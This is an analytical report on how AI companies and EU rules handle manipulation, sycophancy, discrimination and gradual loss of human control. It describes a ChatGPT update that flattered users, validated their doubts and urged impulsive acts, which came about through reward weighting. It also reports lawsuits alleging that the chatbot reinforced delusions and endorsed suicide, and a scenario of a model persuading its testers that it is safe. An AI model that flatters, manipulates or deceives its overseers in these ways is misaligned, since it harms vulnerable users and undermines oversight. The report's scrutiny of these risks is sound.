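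According to Flynn and colleagues, the new level puts into practice the company's research on the mechanisms that drive manipulation by AI, such as false urgency or appeals to fear. Looking at mechanisms helps to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which can't be done by counting changed opinions. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, a change in belief that few people would call a harm.

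The company's procedure starts with early-warning evaluations, which look for signs that a model is approaching a critical level. Staff then carry out a wider assessment, in which they identify risks, analyze the model's abilities and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. If a model reaches a relevant level, the company conducts a safety case review before an external launch, a detailed analysis meant to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The announcement doesn't give the participants, questions or pass mark for the manipulation tests, so an outsider can't tell from it how strict the tests are.

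The wording of the threshold indicates what a good test would have to include. A survey before and after a conversation can detect a change in belief, and a control group can show whether the conversation caused it. Testing behavior also requires giving participants a way to act, such as a chance to spend real money. A test with a single message, the format of most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, wouldn't be enough because the definition refers to a series of interactions.

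No experiment can directly show harm on a severe scale, so Google DeepMind has to infer it from the size of the effect, the number of people a manipulator could reach and the consequences of what those people then do. Estimating those consequences is about as uncertain as Anthropic's doubts suggest, but Google DeepMind made that judgment part of its assessment. The other two companies have no threshold, either because of this uncertainty or for reasons they left unclear.

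### Manipulation returns through compliance documents

Since late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have again covered persuasion in their documents, now calling it harmful manipulation. Each company wrote an additional framework to satisfy new laws, including California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI's is also meant to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers harmful manipulation. The table shows the latest versions the companies have described.

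| Company | Document | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Excluded |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Listed, but without risk tiers |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, revised February 2026 | Not among the listed thresholds |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Covered |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Critical Capability Level |

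Anthropic (2026) describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary view of best practice and the Frontier Compliance Framework as its way of meeting legal requirements. The voluntary policy now has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Manipulation appears only in Anthropic's description of the compliance framework, as do nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2025 version of the voluntary policy covered. The law therefore led Anthropic to assess manipulation, which its voluntary policy still omits.

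OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower severity threshold than its Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It also defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations and election interference, which don't have to cause deaths to count. This removes much of the reason OpenAI seemed to give in 2025 for no longer tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework.

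But manipulation still has little weight in the release decision. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and describes three tiers of ability for each. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach there "exploratory". OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable, so this review leaves out manipulation.

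OpenAI's reasons are that the field is young and that companies may deal with such risks better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. The first reason is weak, because OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory, and it had written four levels for persuasion in 2023. The argument for monitoring is stronger, because an influence operation involves fake accounts and coordinated posting that a test of the model alone won't reveal.

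In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the changes to an unreleased OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face's systems and to concern that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the April 2025 framework, which appears to remain in force.

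### Persuasive power and reach

Even a good test of persuasion would leave part of the risk unmeasured, because the harm also depends on how many people a model reaches. A company can't learn that from an experiment before release, which supports part of the anonymous researcher's case.

A hypothetical example shows how much reach can matter. Suppose a third of voters use a covertly slanted chatbot, and 1 in 100 of them switches from one party to the other. The margin between the parties changes by two points among users and by about 0.7 points overall, enough to reverse only a very close election. If an open campaign instead reaches just 1 in 50 voters but persuades 20 in 100 of them to switch, the margin changes slightly more, by about 0.8 points.

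The weaker influence has almost as much effect because it reaches far more people. OpenAI and its competitors could do this calculation better than anyone else because they know far more about how many people discuss politics with their models.

### Should companies test only what they can measure well?

Some AI safety researchers argue that evaluations should cover only what can be measured. They think laboratory results are often misleading for effects that depend on a complicated society, and that every arbitrary choice in a test's design gives its designers another chance to get the result they want. They also argue that a weak measurement can do more damage than an acknowledged gap, because a company can cite it as proof that a model is safe. They want evaluations to register gradual progress, focus on abilities that clearly worry people, and lead to a useful response.

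This argument is right about overall forecasts of AI's effect on democracy, but it is weaker against tests of persuasion. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a model or not, which is among the most rigorous methods in social science. They measure the result in percentage points, so it shows gradual progress as well as the crossing of a limit. Manipulation also worries many people who have no opinion about AI catastrophe. AI self-improvement, which OpenAI does track, does worse on most of these standards, since it mainly alarms people who already expect very powerful AI.

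The weakest part of the case for including persuasion in the frameworks is that companies lack a clear way to respond to a bad test result. If a biology test shows that a model is dangerous, a company can block questions about pathogens. Persuasion has no similar subject to block, because the skill that helps a fraudster also helps a charity write an appeal or a doctor encourage a patient to stop smoking. A company could limit political uses, require chatbots to disclose their purpose, or restrict automated contact with large numbers of people, but a determined customer could get around some of these measures. Anyone who wants persuasion back in the frameworks needs to explain what a company should do after a bad result.

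Critics have mostly focused on the danger of persuasion. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other research organizations, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's decision ignores context, and that persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Her point also implies that an average can hide large effects on a vulnerable group. If a model moved 98% of its users by 1 point and a vulnerable 2% by 30 points, the average effect would be below 2 points.

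Mowshowitz accepts that society's ability to correct harm later is a good reason to leave some harms out, but argues that people under the influence of a persuasive model may not want to correct anything. At the Critical level, a model might convince its testers that it wasn't dangerous. Harm from a less extreme model can also be hard to reverse. The winner of an election, for example, usually takes office even if voters later regret what persuaded them.

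The argument that risks should be measurable is also too narrow to justify OpenAI's decision, because it concerns only which risks belong in an evaluation, and a safety framework can use other evidence. OpenAI already investigates influence operations that use its products. It could set a level of confirmed misuse at which it would restrict a model or delay the next one, without claiming that any test before release had predicted the harm. Neither of its frameworks sets such a level for manipulation.

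## The list of systemic risks in the EU code for general-purpose AI

OpenAI wrote the framework that brought manipulation back into its documents partly to meet a European Union code of practice. The code covers general-purpose AI, models that can do many different tasks. Its safety chapter names four risks that a company must always assess: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the list in March 2025.

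### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. The provider, the company that puts such a model on the market, must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

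The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

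Most of the later dispute is about what "specific" means. If it means that only the most capable models create the risk, discrimination probably doesn't count, because weak models discriminate too. Discrimination does count if it is enough that a very capable and widely used model makes the harm larger. Karathanasis asked in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* whether providers would exploit such ambiguities.

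The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The code turns the general duty to assess systemic risks into a procedure. A provider that signs must write a safety framework, carry out a full assessment before release, send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) warned that providers who don't sign may face closer scrutiny, because they have to show in some other way that they comply.

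### From six named risks to four

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. They were the current four plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in December 2024, had five "selected" risks, because the drafters had moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight. Discrimination was still one of them. The drafters gave the example of models making high-stakes decisions about large numbers of people, and warned that one model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many products. They put privacy, surveillance and the environment on a list of additional risks that providers had to consider.

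The third draft, from March 2025, cut the selected risks to four and moved discrimination to the other list, which became optional. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) quotes that list, which also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, democratic processes and the environment.

In the final text, the four are "specified" risks, and the other harms are examples that providers must draw on when they compile their own list of possible risks. Concentration of power is now one of the examples.

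| Harm | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | One of six named risks | One of five selected risks | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Privacy | Not among the six | Additional, must be considered | Optional | Example to draw on |
| Environment | Not among the six | Additional, must be considered | Optional | Example to draw on |
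| Concentration of power | Not among the six | Not named | Not on the list as quoted | Example to draw on |

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the advocacy group whose Miranda Bogen criticized OpenAI's change, said in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the third draft left out the environment altogether. But the quoted list includes it.

### The drafters' reasons and their critics

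According to CDT, the drafters justified the third draft by saying that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection rules. The chairs and vice-chairs gave a second reason in a statement published with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They called the link to frontier capabilities the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

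CDT answered the first argument law by law. The EU's rules for online services require risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its rules for digital markets apply to a few designated companies and don't require them to assess risks to rights. The AI Act's protections mostly apply to finished AI systems, but a model may have flaws that the builder of a system based on it can't fix.

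A small company might build a tool for sorting job applications on another company's model. The small company would have to manage risks to applicants' rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. If the model rates some groups lower, the small company may not be able to retrain it. The third draft of the code didn't require the model's provider to tell the small company what it had done to detect bias.

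The critics also disputed the narrow reading of the law. According to the Act's explanatory notes, harmful bias and discrimination are examples of systemic risk, and such risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. That finding is evidence against the idea that discrimination is unrelated to capability, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a systemic risk must be unique to the best models.

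Some of these objections date from the first draft. CDT (2024) complained that the list favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights that were already happening. Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website, made a similar point in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the same draft. It expected that risks with more recent evidence would get too few resources. After the third draft, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) protested to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about the downgrading of risks involving fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

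Large AI companies pushed for a less restrictive code. Several had said they would not sign the second draft, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. ActuIA's *Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI* reported that companies still found the third draft too restrictive.

The final text met some of the critics' demands. It did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, but providers must now look for risks beyond that list. The third draft required risk tiers, or graded levels of danger, only for the selected risks, while the final text requires providers to set tiers or some other limit for every systemic risk they identify.

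### How a provider decides on a fifth risk

A provider starts its search for systemic risks by listing the risks that could come from its model. These are of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider must consider outside research, data on how people use the model, incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office. A provider whose model is popular with recruiters should therefore have hiring discrimination on its list.

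It then examines each risk's nature and sources. Three characteristics from the Act's definition are essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Other characteristics, such as whether the harm happens quickly or is hard to reverse, support classifying a risk as systemic but aren't required. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk.

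Finally, the provider decides which of the risks are systemic. It might accept that hiring discrimination could affect millions of applicants, but conclude that older and weaker models discriminate just as much. On the narrow reading, the risk fails the first essential test and is excluded, so the provider never has to estimate how many people would lose a job because of it. The provider cannot exclude the four specified risks this way, because they always count as systemic.

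If the provider identifies a risk as systemic, it assesses that risk in much the same way as the risk from biological weapons. It writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The Code normally requires measurable risk tiers, but the provider can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk outside the four the Code specifies. An identified risk can therefore go through the whole procedure even if the harm is hard to quantify.

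The Code does not explicitly require a provider to justify each risk it leaves out. The provider must describe in its report to the AI Office how it looked for risks, and it must keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, is stricter because it would commit a company that adopted it to publishing its reasons for including or excluding each risk it considered.

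The Code has stricter requirements for harm that has already happened. If a model leads to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to the environment, the provider must report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The provider must also consider such incidents when it next looks for systemic risks. This could eventually bring discrimination back into risk assessments, though rejected applicants rarely know that a model was involved, let alone which one.

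The documents companies have written for the Code so far show little sign of a fifth risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four, as does METR's template, although METR reminds companies to add any others they select. Cohere's voluntary framework covers discrimination, so companies can add such a risk. The public may not find out whether a provider has taken an additional risk through the Code's full procedure, because the complete documents go to the AI Office. Providers only have to publish summaries, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

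### Measurement, law or lobbying?

Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain well why the drafters dropped discrimination. In the second draft, from December 2024, their considerations in choosing risks included whether providers could assess a risk with methods that exist or that someone could reasonably develop, and whether anyone had already shown that parts of it could be assessed. They chose discrimination on that basis, and it hadn't become harder to measure by March 2025. Nearly half of the ethics measures that Rismani and colleagues collected concern fairness.

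Manipulation stayed on the list although it is harder to test than the other three risks. METR's template defines tiers for those three, but for manipulation it has a note that a measurable tier should be defined. The drafters also endorsed the precautionary principle for risks where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment, which suggests they didn't want to exclude risks for being hard to measure.

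Difficulty of measurement may better explain why the compulsory list omits concentration of power, which depends on markets and governments as well as on any one model. It is a weaker reason for omitting environmental harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from AI to environmental harm with the same method it uses for weapons and cyberattacks. Providers could write a similar scenario, and they have records of their own energy use.

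The legal definition explains the choice better. Even the second draft described manipulation as "specific to high-impact capabilities" but traced discrimination to a model's propensities (its tendencies rather than its skills). On the narrow reading, discrimination was therefore the weakest candidate of the five. The AI Office was already worried about the definition. It noted in the same draft that all providers, including those that didn't sign the code, needed a uniform interpretation of systemic risk, and that the list might belong in official guidelines instead.

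But the definition didn't change between December and March. The second draft quoted it in full and still included discrimination, so the law can't explain why the drafters changed their minds when they did.

Lobbying might explain why discrimination came off the list. A voluntary code is of little use if the largest providers refuse to sign it, and some were threatening to refuse. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw the change as a sign that the drafters were giving in to corporate interests. They reported that a participant at a workshop on March 24 spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. But the workshop took place after the third draft had appeared, and they didn't cite any company that had asked for discrimination to be removed. The drafters had also received 336 responses to the second draft, according to the European Commission's *Third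 Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office had chosen the chairs partly because they had no financial interests at stake.

The drafters were most likely under pressure to shorten the list and used the legal definition to decide which risk to remove. Lobbying may explain the timing, though the evidence for lobbying is circumstantial.

The drafters had a reasonable argument for leaving discrimination to other laws, since an employer knows more about how it uses a model in hiring than the model's provider does. But only the provider can test the model before thousands of employers start using it, and usually only the provider can retrain it. If the provider and the employer can each say that the other is responsible, the harm may be nobody's responsibility.

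### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on providers have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026, with a longer transition for models that were already on the market. The AI Office can now ask a provider that signed the Code for its records of how it chose which risks to assess.

Signing the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a provider broke the Act by assessing only the four specified risks. To find a breach because a provider left out discrimination, the Commission would have to reject the narrow reading of "specific" that the Code's chairs have urged it to adopt.

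## Flattery and emotional reliance in ChatGPT

Discrimination is still missing from the EU's compulsory list, but OpenAI has added another everyday harm to its release tests. On April 25, 2025, ten days after dropping persuasion from its safety framework, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter its users. The company withdrew the update within days. By the end of October, it had estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and had added tests for such conversations.

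AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

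### How the update changed ChatGPT

OpenAI trains a chat model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

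Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Developers can therefore end up rewarding flattery without deciding to, in this case by raising the weight on approval above one-third.

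*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first account of the episode, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant presses thumbs-up that day and doesn't go back to change the rating if the plan later loses them money.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and personality, had experts try the model by hand, checked its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions on topics like suicide and health. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy.

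The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. But the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Since the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, the trial results were likely to look good whether or not the answers were good for people.

Some expert testers said GPT-4o's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, but it hadn't asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

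The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because a company can't cancel every update that makes a few testers uneasy. But it could have delayed this one for a few days to find out what was bothering them. For example, staff could have shown a hundred bad plans to the old and new models and counted how often each model praised the plans. This wouldn't have measured harm to users, but it would have replaced a vague impression with numbers the company could compare.

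The forum post lists research that OpenAI had already published on emotional use of ChatGPT, including a randomized trial with the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI also had staff working on emotional reliance, but their research hadn't become part of the release process. The company said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus". So the harm went untested mainly because studying it and approving releases were separate jobs, and less because it was hard to measure.

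By Sunday, April 27, two days after the update's full release, early usage and feedback had made it clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

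In its May post-mortem, OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch, even if they "aren't perfectly quantifiable today" and A/B results look good. It would rely on proxies or testers' judgment instead. Less than three weeks earlier, it had made measurability a condition for tracking a catastrophic risk, so its standard of evidence was now looser for personality problems than for catastrophic risks. The promise is hard to check from outside because the public rarely hears about launches that a company holds back.

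### Six months from the rollback to the new tests

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025 without a standard release test for emotional reliance or for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania. The company did have some way of comparing models, since its *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

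OpenAI published that post on August 26, the day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and said it would strengthen them in long conversations.

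OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and an updated model on October 3. On October 27 it announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

Research on the harm came first, then the public events, and then the new tests. The public failure in April led OpenAI to promise sycophancy tests, and the tests for reliance and psychosis came two months after the first lawsuit. The lawsuit can't have started that work, because OpenAI had already said in the report it published with GPT-5 that it was developing better benchmarks for emotional distress. The lawsuit may have sped up the work, but the only evidence for that is the timing. OpenAI had the tests within six months of the rollback once it made them a priority, which suggests it could have had them before April if it had prioritized them earlier.

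### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates as shares of weekly users and of messages. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
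|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so the rows can overlap. The total would be 2.96 million people if the groups didn't overlap at all and 1.2 million if they overlapped as much as possible. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the rates hadn't changed, that would mean about 630,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million in each of the other groups.

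To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians, and used a system that flags matching conversations. It warned that the results could change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in method matter a lot.

The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 700 in every million users (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The estimated share would then be 0.16%, more than twice the true figure. A stricter detector could underestimate the share by missing people who hint at their distress or hide it. OpenAI published neither its false-alarm rate nor its miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether its 0.07% estimate is too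 high or too low.

The estimates are still useful, because even if they are off by a factor of two, hundreds of thousands of people in distress talk to ChatGPT every week. But they don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, or how many of these people it helped or harmed.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for 13 kinds of forbidden content. The August model scored lowest on mental health and emotional reliance, the two areas OpenAI tested only after releasing it. It gave an acceptable answer in 27% of the mental health cases and 51% of the emotional reliance cases. Its next-lowest score was 65%, for threatening harassment. OpenAI had built the two new tests from cases its models handled badly, so the scores are a poor measure of how the model behaves in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI had built the older tests the same way, and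 its models did better on them.

The October model scored 93% and 98% on the same two tests. OpenAI also checked the improvement in live conversations and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate responses to difficult conversations. The table shows how much the share of unsatisfactory responses fell on each measure.

| Subject | Automated test | Live conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
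| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every row. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in these areas, so the clinicians should have found a larger improvement. They may have seen a different mix of conversations. But OpenAI also used its guides to teach the model how to respond and to grade its responses, so the automated scores partly measure how well the model learned the guides. The clinicians' ratings are probably the better estimate of the improvement.

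Clinicians' judgments are also an imperfect standard, since pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, no set of rules could match the judgment of 97% of clinicians, so a score of 97% can only mean that the model follows OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI has since turned to risks that build up over time. In February 2026 it described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. These address a weakness of most safety benchmarks, which test a single message. The company reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't give the starting rate. The improvement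 could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and a model that responds safely 90% of the time fails a quarter as often as one that does so 60% of the time. The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they don't address emotional reliance.

### The lawsuits by December 2026

*Raine* was the first of many cases. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* lists seven more from late 2025, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. On February 3, 2026, a Superior Court judge granted a request to coordinate the California cases (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). There were twelve at first, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

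*Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, links the coordinated cases to GPT-4o. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the number of coordinated lawsuits had grown to 33 by December 1.

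The family in that article is suing over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15, in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) says he had no history of mental health problems. The family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If that is true, ChatGPT failed seriously six months after OpenAI's scores improved. Two other plaintiffs in the October filings, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversations with ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

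OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would put it outside product liability law. This was still in dispute on December 1. The families in *Raine* and related cases want to use strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. If courts agree that ChatGPT is a service, the families can still claim negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI's own account of overruling its testers' doubts could become evidence on that question. Other companies may decide to publish less, as the legal advice quoted by Casper and colleagues recommends.

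A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause his estate's suit while a state court hears the case over his mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge returned that case to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Because these cases are largely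 about what OpenAI told the public, the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

### Low rates, benefits and causes

OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment on the lawsuits, saying the first filings leave out many circumstances. It also points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are in crisis. Both points are fair, and lawsuits are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because families sue over the worst outcomes and people ChatGPT helped have no reason to go to court.

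The argument from low rates is weaker, because a harm or benefit that is rare per user can still be very large in total. If ChatGPT's responses determined whether 1 in 1,200 of the 1.2 million people who show suicidal intent in a given week lived or died, that would be 1,000 people. Those could be deaths or lives saved, and the percentages don't show which.

Some people will tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell anyone else, and it may persuade them to call a helpline. These benefits count in ChatGPT's favor, but the dispute is mostly about how the chatbot should behave, not whether people should have one. A less flattering ChatGPT would still be available at any hour. In OpenAI's own tests of the safety summaries, users of ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them, so at least one safeguard seems to have little downside for other users.

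The strongest part of the defense is that causation is hard to establish. People who are already unwell may turn to ChatGPT more often, in which case heavy use and distress would go together even if the chatbot did no harm. Even when a transcript shows that a response was terrible, it can't show what would have happened without that response.

OpenAI could get closer to an answer with the A/B tests it already runs, which give different versions of a model to different users. As well as thumbs-up ratings, it could count signs of distress in each group over the following weeks. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% requires about 290,000 people per group, and the two groups together would be less than 0.1% of weekly users. The results would need careful interpretation, because a warmer model might lead people to reveal more distress without causing any,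 and signs in a chat are only a proxy for what happens to someone. Outside researchers can't run this experiment because OpenAI holds the conversations and decides which version each user gets.

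## Loss of skill and control spread across many AI users

OpenAI could test whether ChatGPT causes distress by changing that one product and following its users. Other harms build up over years or across many organizations, and each use of AI that contributes to them looks harmless or even helpful. A doctor who uses AI to spot growths in the bowel may find more of them that day but slowly get worse at finding them without it. A firm that replaces its junior analysts with AI may serve its customers better, but if every firm does the same, nobody trains the next generation of senior analysts.

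Capability evaluations tend to miss the loss of skill and control across many users, and OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion tends to exclude it. The damage depends on how many people rely on AI, how long they rely on it, and what they stop doing themselves.

A controlled trial can count a loss of skill as a benefit of AI. Suppose doctors find growths in 28% of patients before AI arrives. A year later, they find them in 28% of patients when they use AI and 22% when they don't. A trial comparing those two groups would show a gain of six percentage points from AI, although neither group is better off than patients were before. The doctors' decline is visible only when the 22% is compared with the rate before AI arrived.

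### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It argues in six steps that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future without a sudden takeover by AI.

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
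2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to give them a say.
3. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
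5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
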